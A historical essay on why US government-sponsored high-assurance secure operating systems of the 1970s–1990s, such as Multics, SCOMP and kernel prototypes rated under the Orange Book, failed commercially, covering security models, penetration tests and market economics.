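# Why government-backed high-assurance computing of the 1970s to 1990s failed commercially

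## What the government wanted and what the top security rating required

High-assurance computing means building computer systems with strong evidence, from disciplined design, analysis and mathematical proof, that they enforce their security rules. From about 1970 into the 1990s its main sponsor was the United States government, especially the Air Force, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, the Pentagon's research funder) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. These agencies wanted a machine that could run hostile software without letting it leak the secrets stored there. Engineers built such machines, and a few earned the government's highest security rating, but hardly anyone bought them. The offices that held the secrets mostly bought the same commercial computers as everyone else.

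### Uncleared users on a machine that holds secrets

Early military computers ran in batch mode. Operators in a locked vault ran one job at a time and could clear the machine between a secret job and an ordinary one. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, ended that separation by letting many people work at once from terminals, perhaps in other buildings, while their programs and data sat side by side in main memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the military's worry about computer security to this change. They date its first clear public statement to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the NSA told a computer conference that a secure system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. Some products then on sale stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it, which left classified data exposed. Peters optimistically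 guessed that a properly designed operating system would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how the problem soon arose at the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which carried cargo and passengers for all the services. Most of this traffic was unclassified, but the same aircraft and crews sometimes flew classified missions for special operations or military emergencies. By 1970 the command wanted to handle those missions on the mainframes it was about to receive, while people with no security clearance went on using the same machines. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon had a milder version of the problem, because programmers with Secret clearances were to write models there that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

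Both offices wanted multilevel security, in which one computer holds data of several classifications for users with different clearances, without leaks between levels.

A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had been studying the question since 1967. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware Report. It found that existing technology could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not in an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. The answer for the Airlift Command was therefore no. The task force advised against putting classified data in an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. It also warned, as Lipner notes, that average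 commercial software would lack the necessary controls because its makers had never designed for them.

Security directives then in force banned the use of shared machines for classified work. The task force asked the Pentagon to relax the ban so that people could gain experience with these machines.

### The Anderson Report and its $100 million

Major Roger Schell, who joined the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in 1971, thought Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel. Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's view that the unsolved danger was the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system from inside. No known attempt by a "tiger team", a group hired to break in, had failed. The panel estimated that finding and exploiting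 a flaw in virtually any current system would cost under $3,000. According to the panel, the owner and manufacturer of one large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 repairs after a break-in. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work.

The panel concluded that designers had to build security in from the start. It said manufacturers had instead designed against accidents, because deliberate attack seemed unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. The problem was therefore as much about the market as about engineering, and nothing the panel proposed would change the market.

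To show that the problem was worth solving, the panel estimated that the Air Force was losing about $100 million a year to workarounds because it lacked multilevel systems. Offices bought separate computers for separate classifications, ran secret jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine (a practice called running "system high").

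The $100 million figure is thinly supported. The panel took $342 million a year for data-processing staff and equipment, added $5 million for physical security, and applied its own judgement that the workarounds raised the cost of a system by about 40 percent, within a range from 10 to over 100 percent. In a footnote it called the 40 percent a share of total cost, which would give $139 million. The total is $100 million only if 40 percent is the markup on what the work would otherwise have cost. A bigger problem is that the figure estimated what many commands together spent because they lacked secure machines, not what any one office would pay for one.

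In response to this loss, the panel proposed spending about $8 million over six years to develop a prototype, and about $21 million more on supporting work, interim fixes and longer-range research. Lipner, who sat on the panel, later found it surprising that its report did not mention the computer industry, which sells to a broad market and treats the government as one customer among many. The panel assumed that once the research was complete, the government would issue a specification and capable suppliers would respond.

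### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The panel's lasting contribution was the reference monitor, a design idea that Schell had formulated. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access by a subject to an object against a set of rules. A subject is anything active in the computer, such as a user or a program running for a user, and an object is anything that holds information, such as a file or a printer. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely.

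Those requirements are stricter than they look. The panel applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of its code ran with the memory check switched off, so some accesses bypassed the monitor. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and the tiger teams had already shown that it could not protect itself.

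A security kernel is the hardware and small core of software that implement a reference monitor. The rest of the operating system has to go through the kernel for access, like any other program, so a bug or planted flaw outside the kernel cannot break the security rules. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that a demonstration kernel that the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the Air Force, wrote for a minicomputer had around 1,000 instructions. A small kernel also needs few authors, so it was practical to vet them all and lock up the machine they worked on, to guard against a spy planting a hidden way in.

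The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security rules to hold. It includes the kernel and usually other parts.

### Two rules, and what they could not cover

A monitor needs rules to enforce. The ones that prevailed came from two MITRE researchers working with Air Force money, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, and from the reports that followed. Every subject and every object carries a label, made of a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) and a set of compartments for special topics such as nuclear weapons. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. The rules are:

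- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject may read one object while writing to another only if the label of the object it writes to dominates the label of the object it reads.

Clerks with paper files had always followed the first rule. The second is needed because a program can leak secrets without its user's knowledge. For example, someone with no clearance might write a useful report formatter and hide a few lines in it that copy whatever it formats into an unclassified file. Daniel Edwards of the NSA introduced the name Trojan horse for such a program. When an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs it on a Top Secret report, it runs with the analyst's authority, so it is allowed to read the report. It writes the copy, and its author later opens the unclassified file, so the report leaks even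 though nobody has read up.

Discretionary access control, in which a file's owner sets its permissions, does not help because the program can do whatever the analyst can do. The no-write-down rule blocks the copy because a program that has the Top Secret report open cannot write to an unclassified file. This works even though no one has inspected the formatter or suspects it. Such rules, which the system sets from labels and users cannot override, are called mandatory access control.

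Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change of state obeys the two rules and the owners' own permissions, the system stays secure. An evaluator could therefore check the kernel's operations one at a time instead of trying to imagine every attack. Schell told an Air Force readership in 1979 that a kernel that precisely followed the model was penetration-proof, even against attacks its designers had never thought of. Later critics thought much less of the theorem and of how well the model fit real office work.

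One difficulty appeared as soon as people tried to build systems with the rules. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printers, must run at Top Secret to read a Top Secret document. The no-write-down rule then forbids it to put a Secret or unclassified document in the queue for that document's level. Unless the site builds a separate print path for every classification, somebody has to exempt the spooler from the rule and rely on it never to mix levels. Bell and LaPadula called such a program a trusted subject. Backup programs and network interfaces needed the same exemption, and every exempt program joined the trusted computing base, where it needed as much scrutiny as the kernel.

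The other difficulty was the covert channel, a path that leaks information through something not meant to carry it. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of an ordinary file lock. A Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both read a certain unclassified file, but only the uncleared one may write to it. As in any practical shared system, a write fails while another program is reading the file. A Trojan horse running at Top Secret can therefore open the file to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0, while its partner tries to write at agreed times and notes whether each attempt fails. This leaks secrets one bit at a time without breaking either rule, because the lock is not an object in the model. Other channels use timing, for instance by keeping the processor busy until an agreed time.

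Designers could narrow these channels but not close them all. A 1976 theoretical result showed that no general procedure can determine whether any given protection system is safe, and each countermeasure slowed the machine for legitimate users. Buyers therefore had to decide how much leakage to accept. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, knew of one user who would accept a channel about as fast as a teletype but not one as fast as a line printer.

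### From building systems to grading them

Until the late 1970s the government hired research contractors to build secure systems or write specifications for them. Walker changed this approach. He had worked at the NSA, ran computer security research at ARPA from 1974, and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Under the new strategy, computer makers would build secure products at their own expense, for sale to anyone, and the government would test and grade them. Lipner could not establish exactly where the strategy came from.

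Walker explained the reasoning in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980). The Pentagon already ran on commercial operating systems, and its needs were too similar to other customers' to justify the cost of developing its own. Officials had asked manufacturers for secure systems for years but could not say what would count as one, so a manufacturer risked developing a product that the Pentagon would refuse. Walker's remedy was to pay for two demonstration systems, publish how the contractors had built them, and offer to evaluate whatever industry produced. He believed that a "large and rapidly growing marketplace" existed for the technology if it suited general use, but his paper did not estimate the market's size.

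The plan also needed an organisation to house the graders. The NSA was the obvious choice, but it was used to dictating designs to cleared contractors in secret, and Walker wanted an open office that would persuade firms. When he proposed a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President. They settled on a separate body within the NSA. It opened in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center.

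The government could fund research and prototypes, write criteria and grade products against them, and buy machines for its own offices. The Anderson panel had assumed that it would fund a prototype and then buy. Under Walker's plan, the government would fund demonstrations and evaluate products, while manufacturers would carry the main cost of development and recover it from sales. Many separate offices, each with its own budget, would decide whether to buy. Lipner writes that manufacturers disliked this plan less than the old one because a grade intruded on their designs less than a government specification would. But a grade did not guarantee any purchases. When the Department of Defense (1985) reissued the criteria, an assistant secretary's foreword made them mandatory for the department's own security evaluations but did not tell any office to buy a product of a given grade.

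### The classes, and the demands of A1

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, called the Orange Book after its cover, sorted systems into seven classes, each adding requirements to the one below. An early draft and a 1982 speech by Schell, by then deputy director of the new centre, named candidates for each class. Lipner lists these candidates, which give a better idea of the rating scale than the official class titles do.

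| Class | Official title | Main demand | Candidates named in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | None | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Owners control access to their files | Mature commercial systems such as Unix |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Control down to the individual user, audit records, no leftover data in reused storage | IBM mainframes with an add-on security package |
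| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Labels and mandatory access control | Honeywell's GCOS 3, modified for military command centres |
| B2 | Structured Protection | A formal model of the security rules | Multics, a Honeywell time-sharing system, as modified for the Air Force Data Services Center |
| B3 | Security Domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | A version of Multics with a security kernel, cancelled in 1976 |
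| A1 | Verified Design | Formal proof that the specification fits the model | Government-funded kernel systems such as KSOS, KVM and SCOMP |

The big step was from C2 to B1, where mandatory control began. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected makers to enter at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then meet customer demand by building the B2-to-A1 systems that real multilevel work needed. No commercial product of 1982 was listed above B2, and the top two rows held only a cancelled project and government-funded developments.

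An A1 system had the same security features as a B3 system, but its maker had to provide more evidence that it was secure. The maker had to write the design as a formal specification, in a mathematical language, and show that it obeyed the security model, using a verification tool that the centre had endorsed and informal argument where the tool fell short. The maker also had to use formal methods to search the specification for covert channels, control every change to the system throughout its life, and deliver copies in a way that let customers detect tampering.

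A1 required design proof, which shows that a specification obeys the security model. An informal demonstration and testing were enough to show that the program obeyed the specification, so code proof was not required. The maker also did not have to prove anything about the compiler or the hardware.

The drafters had originally wanted to require proof of the source code as well as the design. A 1979 MITRE proposal had ranked code proof above design proof, and drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, Verified Implementation. The published version reduced A2 to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute the change to the practical difficulty of proving code. One of the few finished code proofs covered a program of just over 4,000 lines, and highly trained specialists had managed between two and six lines a day, or roughly 700 to 2,000 working days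 in total. Fewer than 200 people had the skill, and the kernels then in prospect were considerably larger than that program.

Some researchers thought the compromise was worthless. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had written one of the leading automatic theorem provers, complained in 1985 that on several government projects one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification for the proof. They argued that a proof about the specification gives no reason to trust the code. Their logic is hard to answer, and under an A1 rating only informal checking connected the proved design to the running system.

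Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute that did much of the early verification work, defended design proof on other grounds. He argued that proving code is pointless if the specification is wrong, and that trying to prove a design is a good way to find its flaws. He also thought complete proof was unrealistic for a commercial product, because the vendor was usually three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation finished.

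## Multics and the government prototypes of the 1970s

The Air Force first tried out labels and kernels on Multics, a large time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began building in the mid-1960s. Its designers saw it as a computing utility, in which customers with conflicting interests would share one machine and need protection from each other. ARPA paid MIT's share of the cost. Bell Labs withdrew in 1969 over the expense and delays, and Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business the next year.

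ARPA funded Multics, but that did not make it a military design. According to the developers' history on the Multicians website, the agency encouraged work on security, which suited designers who already wanted an uncrackable system. Still, a 1965 design paper quoted in Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* disclaimed any protection against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage".

### Segments, rings and PL/I

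Multics divided memory into segments, each with its own permissions for reading, writing and executing. It also ran programs at numbered levels of privilege called rings. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and user programs ran in outer rings. A program could enter an inner ring only at fixed entry points. Ring 0 had about 1,200 entry points in 1974, and user programs could call 157 of them.

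Such a design is weakest when ring 0 does a job for a user program. The program passes ring 0 the address of some data, and ring 0, which can access anything, has to check that the program had a right to that data. Software made this check on the first Multics machine, the GE 645, and hardware took it over on the successor, the Honeywell 6180.

The programmers wrote most of Multics in PL/I, a high-level language, at a time when operating systems were normally written in assembly code. Karger and Schell argue in *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective, that this choice spared Multics from buffer overflows, in which a program copies in more data than it has set aside space for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In C, a later language, a program finds the end of a piece of text by looking for a zero byte, so an overlong copy goes ahead unless the programmer remembers to prevent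 it. A PL/I programmer has to declare a maximum length, and the compiled code cuts off whatever exceeds it.

The hardware also prevented programs from executing segments marked as data, so an attacker could not disguise instructions as input and then run them. An address past the end of a segment caused a fault instead of reaching the next segment. Stacks, which hold a program's working data and return addresses, grew upwards, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of overwriting the return address.

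### The 1974 break-in

In 1972 Schell's division picked Multics as a candidate for the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon. The Air Force proposed a research project to strengthen the system's security, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. Schell and a young lieutenant, Paul Karger, therefore set out to show that it was not.

Because both men had worked on Multics at MIT, a story later arose that they had broken in with special privileges. They say they used none on the machines they attacked. The Air Force bought ordinary computer time on MIT's Multics and on Honeywell's in Phoenix, and any MIT user could read the source code. The two men debugged their attack programs on a third Multics, at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, so that the target machine would show one isolated oddity rather than a string of failures.

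At MIT, the two men exploited an obsolete entry point to the supervisor, left over from a thesis. It no longer did anything, but it handled its arguments incorrectly, and that was enough to make the supervisor patch itself. They used it to install a tool that could read any file and alter any location in memory, and they copied the password file. They also erased the changed file dates that would have given them away. Multics squared each password and discarded some of the bits before storing it, which should have left an attacker with 32 candidates. A compiler bug in the squaring raised the number to a few hundred. At a meeting in a Honeywell conference room, the team handed the developer who had written this code his own password on a slip of paper.

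Karger and Schell's more important demonstration concerned trap doors, hidden entry points that someone plants on purpose. They put one into the 645's software that opened only to a secret key, so that no tester would trigger it by accident. Because the 645 was being phased out, that trap door was never distributed. They planted another in the 6180 development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. It was harmless as installed, but changing one instruction would have activated it. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it for about a year, until an audit at General Motors' Multics site turned up an odd error code.

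According to the Multicians website, no one ever discovered a back door in a 6180. Karger and Schell, who planted the back door, are more reliable on this point. They report that it was discovered, citing a history of the General Motors site published on the same website.

The Pentagon had required Honeywell to deliver source code, so that it could inspect and recompile the whole system. Karger and Schell pointed out that this might not help, because someone could alter the PL/I compiler to insert a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system, and to insert the alteration again whenever it compiled itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built such a compiler and made the idea famous in a 1984 lecture, crediting an "unknown Air Force document". The A1 rule that vendors must rebuild new versions with a strictly controlled compiler comes from the same argument.

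Karger and Schell judged the design of Multics significantly better than those of its contemporaries. They thought the system was acceptable in a benign setting where everyone held at least a Secret clearance, but not in an open one, and they proposed using it as the base for a system that would be acceptable in open settings.

### Labels in every copy

Honeywell now agreed to the enhancements. Its engineers added the Access Isolation Mechanism, which labeled every user and object and enforced both Bell-LaPadula rules. The mechanism did not address timing channels.

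Accounts differ on who paid. Van Vleck names ARPA, which wanted to show the military using its research, and a Honeywell office in Minneapolis that hoped to sell machines to the data centre. The Multicians history describes Air Force contract money that the developers needed. Karger and Schell also mention a security enhancements contract with the Air Force, so Honeywell, ARPA and the Air Force probably all contributed.

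The data centre eventually installed six Multics machines by Van Vleck's count (the Multicians history gives five). Only two held data of more than one classification, and everyone who used the classified machines had a clearance. So the Pentagon used Multics for the milder problem it had started with, and the Military Airlift Command's problem of uncleared users remained unsolved.

The Air Force wanted the ordinary commercial product rather than a special model, at the lowest price and with civilian customers sharing the cost of maintenance. Honeywell therefore shipped mandatory controls in every copy of Multics, with all data and users set to the lowest label so that customers who did not care about the controls would never notice them. Karger and Schell think this mattered a great deal, because anyone who wrote applications for Multics had to make them work with labels. Other manufacturers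 later sold mandatory controls as an option, and many application developers did not know it existed.

It also seems to have had little effect on speed. Schroeder, Clark and colleagues (1977) wrote in *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* that Multics ran no differently in production with the mechanism than without it.

### Project Guardian

Labels did not remove the weakness that had let Karger and Schell in. Some 54,000 lines of source code could compromise security, and a hundred or more programmers had worked on them. No auditor could understand all of it. Schell's remedy was Project Guardian, a plan to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. The Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell paid for it. MIT experimented with simpler structures, while MITRE and later SRI wrote formal specifications. (SCOMP, a secure communications processor that would sit in front of Multics, began as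 part of the same effort.)

Under the plan, analysts would finish the specifications and prove that they obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, while programmers would rewrite the supervisor to be as easy to verify as the state of the art allowed. Connecting the code to the specifications was the hard part, because no one could yet prove programs of that size correct. Schroeder and colleagues proposed combining proof where it was feasible, review by small expert teams who would try to understand every statement, a period of real use in which engineers would trace each failure to its source, and penetration testing by a tiger team.

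MIT's main job was to find out what could be removed from the kernel. The linker, which connects programs to each other as they run, did not need to be there, and removing it cut 2,000 lines. Of the 10,000 lines that handled logins and accounting, fewer than 1,000 had to stay. After adding estimates for network handling, system start-up and a rewrite of the remaining assembly code in PL/I, the group estimated a total cut of 28,000 lines, which would leave 26,000. Trial versions accounted for about 12,000 lines of that cut, and most of the rest was projected.

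The group had hoped for a smaller kernel. Part of the difficulty came from conveniences that no one had thought of as security features. Multics charged users only for disk pages that contained something other than zeros. When a program read an all-zero page, the system had to allocate a page and adjust the account, so a read caused a write, which could cross a classification boundary and create a covert channel. File access was also difficult because a user could have permission for a file inside directories he was not allowed to look at. The system had to lead him to the file without confirming any of the names on the way. One of the MIT researchers solved this by having the kernel return a plausible identifier for every name the user tried, whether or not it existed, and refuse access only at the end. Schroeder and colleagues called this solution elegant but unsatisfying.

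A kernel of 26,000 lines was still a lot of code to verify. Specialists later completed a code proof of a much smaller program at a pace of two to six lines a day. At that pace, the kernel would have taken roughly 4,300 to 13,000 working days, if the method scaled at all.

Schroeder and colleagues also concluded that a secure system need have no performance penalty, which they called a very strong conclusion. Their evidence does not fully support it. The redesigned login service ran only about 3 percent slower, but recoding part of the memory manager in PL/I seemed to halve the speed of that code, and they never completed the trial of the new process scheduler. Van Vleck remembers the prototypes noticeably hurting performance, a problem Honeywell did not have the developers to fix. None of Guardian's simplifications reached the product.

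The Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the service's computer security work in August 1976. Schroeder and colleagues write that their project was suspended in October, when the MIT experiments and most of the specifications were complete. Van Vleck traces the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Karger and Schell object that the work was going well, was cheap by Pentagon standards, and was widely supported by user agencies in the Army, Navy and Air Force, though they are not neutral, since Schell ran it. MacKenzie and Pottinger find that Schell and his colleagues lost the backing of their superiors, who may have doubted that one service should pay to solve a problem for the whole Defense Department, and that support in Congress then weakened too.

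These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Offices in three services wanted a secure multilevel computer, but one service was paying for the research, and its commanders could expect only a share of the benefit. The $100 million loss that the Anderson panel reported was spread out in the same way. Schell objected to the decision publicly in a 1979 article for Air Force readers, reprinted as Schell (2013), *Computer Security*. It opens with an imaginary KGB officer telling his comrades that they can get into almost any American defence computer.

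The market had no part in Guardian's end, because nobody ever offered a kernel version of Multics for sale.

### The B2 rating and the end of Multics

Multics continued as a Honeywell product, and Honeywell's federal sales arm paid to put it through the new Orange Book evaluation. In 1971, Honeywell had sold the military 35 mainframes running the GCOS operating system for its worldwide command and control system. Earl Boebert, who managed the special projects office for Multics, later explained that his side of the company wanted the evaluation so it could move the military from GCOS to Multics. Honeywell's Phoenix division hated the idea because it was developing its own successor to GCOS.

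Evaluation began in December 1982 and should have been a formality, since the Orange Book's B2 class was written with Multics in mind. Instead, the evaluators found that Multics kept no record of successful accesses and did not properly separate its administrators' roles, and that much of the required testing and design documentation did not exist. David Bell, who had co-written the security model, was by then at the NSA, and a colleague asked him to look over the paperwork. He found nothing that connected the design documents to the model they cited, so he wrote the connection himself.

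Olin Sibert, a consultant to the evaluators who knew Multics well, expected the penetration test to find no serious flaws. After a day of brainstorming, he coded a working attack that evening. Between February and July 1984, the team explored 84 possible flaws and confirmed 70. Three-quarters of those were not exploitable, but five let an ordinary logged-in user take over the system. The search took one to two person-years.

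All five were coding errors rather than design errors. One supervisor routine used a ring number supplied by its caller to decide where in memory to write. It checked that the number was not too low but did not check whether it was too high. The team also found that the 6180's hardware checks did not solve the old problem of validating arguments. A user program could change its data after ring 0 had checked it and before ring 0 used it, so the supervisor had to make its own copy first. This is a fair test of the Anderson panel's argument for a kernel, because Multics had good architecture and careful programmers, and more than 50,000 lines of code still contained five mistakes that exposed the whole system.

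Honeywell fixed the flaws, and Multics received its B2 rating on 1 September 1985. According to Sibert, the evaluators relied heavily on promises of further tests and documents. Honeywell never delivered them, because in June 1986 the company cancelled Multics and closed the Cambridge laboratory that developed it. Van Vleck's chronology attributes this to Bull, the French firm that took over Honeywell's computer business. A planned successor called Opus, aimed at B3, was cancelled in 1988. The NSA ran a Multics machine, Dockmaster, until 1998, and the last Multics site shut down in 2000.

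Van Vleck gives no official reason for the cancellation, but *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* (Shapiro, 2004) gives a good economic explanation. It describes Multics, at its commercial launch in 1973, as arguably the perfect answer to the problems of 1964. Multics was expensive and served a whole organisation from one central machine, while Digital Equipment Corporation was selling small computers that a single department could buy. It also depended on hardware support for segments and rings, which the processors the industry was settling on lacked, so it could not move to cheaper machines as they appeared.

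If Shapiro is right, security neither caused the cancellation of Multics nor prevented it. Multics received its B2 rating nine months before the cancellation, too late to show whether the rating would have sold machines. Van Vleck thinks the evaluation may have kept Multics going for a few extra years, and that the promise of a rating may have sold some systems. The evaluation certainly made Multics more expensive to maintain, because after 1985 every change to the security software needed a separate audit by specially trained staff and another round of tests.

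### Kernels that stalled and a network that lost

Guardian was the government's largest attempt to build a kernel, but other groups also had trouble, mostly with proof.

The most ambitious prototype was the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, which SRI began in 1973 with grants from government agencies. The researchers designed a whole operating system, partly because they thought a kernel tied its users to one security model. They specified it as a hierarchy of modules in a 400-page document and put considerable effort into showing that the specification obeyed the model. They did much less to show that any program obeyed the specification, and in their 1980 report they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

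A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a kernel to let Unix run securely on a PDP-11 minicomputer and tried to verify the low-level code itself. It had verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel when the work stopped. The developers said that they could have verified the rest with sufficient resources.

Two of the A1 candidates of 1982, KSOS (the Kernelized Secure Operating System) and KVM/370, still had no rating of B2 or higher by 1990. KSOS put a kernel beneath a Unix-like system, and KVM/370 did the same for IBM's System/370 mainframes. The KVM/370 developers settled for covert channels of "acceptable bandwidths". Marvin Schaefer, one of the centre's senior staff, recalled an "insurrection" among the evaluators against both KSOS and Multics that he had to step in to settle.

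Autodin II was a different sort of project because it had a customer, the Defense Department, which wanted a packet-switching network that could carry traffic of several classifications. The department took bids from two teams. One, which included the main contractor for ARPA's own network, proposed to build a similar network and encrypt the traffic. The other, led by Western Union, proposed switches with a security kernel and formal verification, and won in late 1976. But the request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the requirements for formal specification, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification".

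The network eventually received its security certification, but by then it was two and a half years late, and officials had doubts about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. In 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to a version of the encrypted alternative, which protected secrets without requiring the department to trust the switches that carried them. The kernel design lost to a cheaper way of meeting the same need, even with the government as a committed buyer.

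### Was everything after Multics weaker?

In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell claimed that Multics had offered considerably stronger security than most systems then on sale. Buffer overflows had become one of the most common ways to break into a computer, but the published history of Multics security problems contained essentially none. Most operating systems on Intel-style processors had only recently begun to use the hardware's ability to refuse to execute data. Size had also moved in the wrong direction. By their admittedly inexact figures, all of ring 0 occupied about 628 kilobytes in 1973, while the NSA's security module for Linux and its example rules took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself.

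Their sharpest point was that evaluators in the 1980s had considered Multics, even with its security labels, fit only for a closed setting, yet by 2002 governments and companies were connecting weaker systems to the open Internet.

The claim is reasonably sound for the design but less so for the code. The 1984 testers needed only a person-year or two to find five ways of taking control of Multics, and the unchecked ring number resembles a buffer overflow, since it let a caller write outside the table that the routine was supposed to change. Conditions also favored Multics. It ran in a locked room under trained operators, the evaluation left out its network software, and every flaw the testers found required a login. Nobody knows how secure it would have been with millions of strangers probing it.

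Shapiro agrees that Unix and Windows failed to keep or replace the security foundations of Multics, but he denies that anyone needs its rings and segments. He thinks a simple division between user and supervisor, with ordinary paged memory, is enough. His examples are the Gemini kernel, built to A1 standards on an Intel processor, and KeyKOS, which protected many small processes from one another on commodity chips. KeyKOS is the better example, because Karger and Schell cite Gemini as one of the few systems that did use Intel's segments.

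Mainstream manufacturers ignored the better techniques. Karger and Schell report that most of them would explain this by saying the market will not pay for high assurance, while customers say no one has ever offered them a mainstream product that has it.

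## SCOMP, GEMSOS and Blacker: systems that earned the top rating

Multics reached only a B2 rating, and most other kernels of the 1970s were never finished. But SCOMP, a secure communications processor that Honeywell began under Project Guardian as a companion to Multics, became the first system to earn an A1 rating. GEMSOS, a kernel that Roger Schell developed in the mid-1980s, also earned an A1, as did Blacker, a set of encryption devices for the Defense Department's own network. Of the three, only Blacker had a customer waiting from the start. SCOMP lost money, and GEMSOS survived as a component in other people's equipment.

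### SCOMP

A Multics mainframe communicated with its terminals through a separate machine, the Datanet 355. Traffic of every classification passed through this machine, so secrets could have leaked there even if the mainframe's security kernel were perfect. Lipner explains that under the Guardian plan, SCOMP would replace the Datanet and have its own security kernel.

Honeywell's *Secure Communications Processor Specification* (1976) is dated June, two months before the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work. Stephen Walker at ARPA kept the research funded, and Honeywell would now finish the hardware and run a kernel-based operating system resembling Unix on it. This turned a part for one mainframe into a small general-purpose computer. The project was still a government research contract, and Honeywell's contracting arm built the machine, not the divisions that designed the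 company's commercial computers. Lipner thinks the researchers of the time had not yet tackled, or perhaps fully recognised, the problem of turning such work into products.

The finished system combined special hardware with an operating system called STOP, the SCOMP Trusted Operating Program. MacKenzie and Pottinger put the kernel at about 10,000 lines of Pascal, well below the 26,000 lines that the Guardian researchers had projected for Multics. They put the trusted software outside the kernel at about 10,000 more lines, written in C. The print-spooler problem suggests why so much trusted code would be needed there.

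Honeywell's engineers verified the kernel's design with SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology, one of three sets of tools endorsed by the government's evaluation centre. They formally specified each kernel operation's effect on the system's variables. One SRI tool traced how information could flow from one variable to another, and a theorem prover helped show that the flows obeyed the security rules. When the prover could not show that a flow was allowed, a person had to determine whether the cause was a real flaw, a covert channel or a limitation of the tool.

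This took a great deal of work. A 1985 account quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger describes the verification tools as often very slow, hard to use and unable to fully process a complex specification, which left many areas for "tedious hand analysis". The centre had made matters worse by requiring toolmakers to convert their tools to run on Multics, the system the centre used. Walker, by then out of government, complained that the conversion used up everybody's energy just as the world was moving to stand-alone machines, and did nothing to improve the tools.

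Engineers had much less experience verifying the trusted software outside the kernel than verifying the kernel itself, according to *Trusted Software Verification*, a case study of that part of SCOMP. A trusted program has permission to break the no-write-down rule, so a proof that the kernel enforces the rule does not cover what the program does. The engineers have to state what the program may do with its exemption and then show that it does nothing else.

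SCOMP had an advantage over later candidates because its development had helped to shape the evaluation criteria. According to an article in *;login:*, the experience of developing Multics, SCOMP and KSOS substantially influenced the Orange Book. Honeywell requested an evaluation between July and September 1982, about a year before the criteria were final, according to the DoD Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*. SCOMP still took about three years to earn its A1 rating, which MacKenzie and Pottinger date to 1985. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, written during the evaluation, calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with formal verification.

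### Under 30 sales

SCOMP was commercially available, but few customers bought it. In a 1993 interview with Pottinger about Honeywell's experience, C. Bonneau put sales of the original version at "under 30" and said it never broke even. This is one person's recollection, but nothing in the other accounts suggests a larger number.

When Honeywell later decided to rework SCOMP for newer and more sophisticated hardware, its marketing staff found that an A1 system would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than a B3 system. Honeywell therefore did no more formal work and aimed for B3.

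A1 adds only evidence to B3, so Honeywell's staff were in effect estimating how many customers would pay for evidence alone. If the successor had sold as many machines as the original, 5 percent would have meant one or perhaps two extra sales, too few to pay for a proof team at any plausible price per machine.

The figure does not measure demand for multilevel security. It was also a guess by salespeople about a market in which only one general-purpose computer had ever held an A1 rating, but they knew the government as a customer. Bonneau recalled that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which officials would then waive or water down. He said the government had been saying all along that it needed this type of system, yet the market never became as large as people expected. A company that had seen a few requests watered down would build something cheaper than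 the A1 system that the original wording called for.

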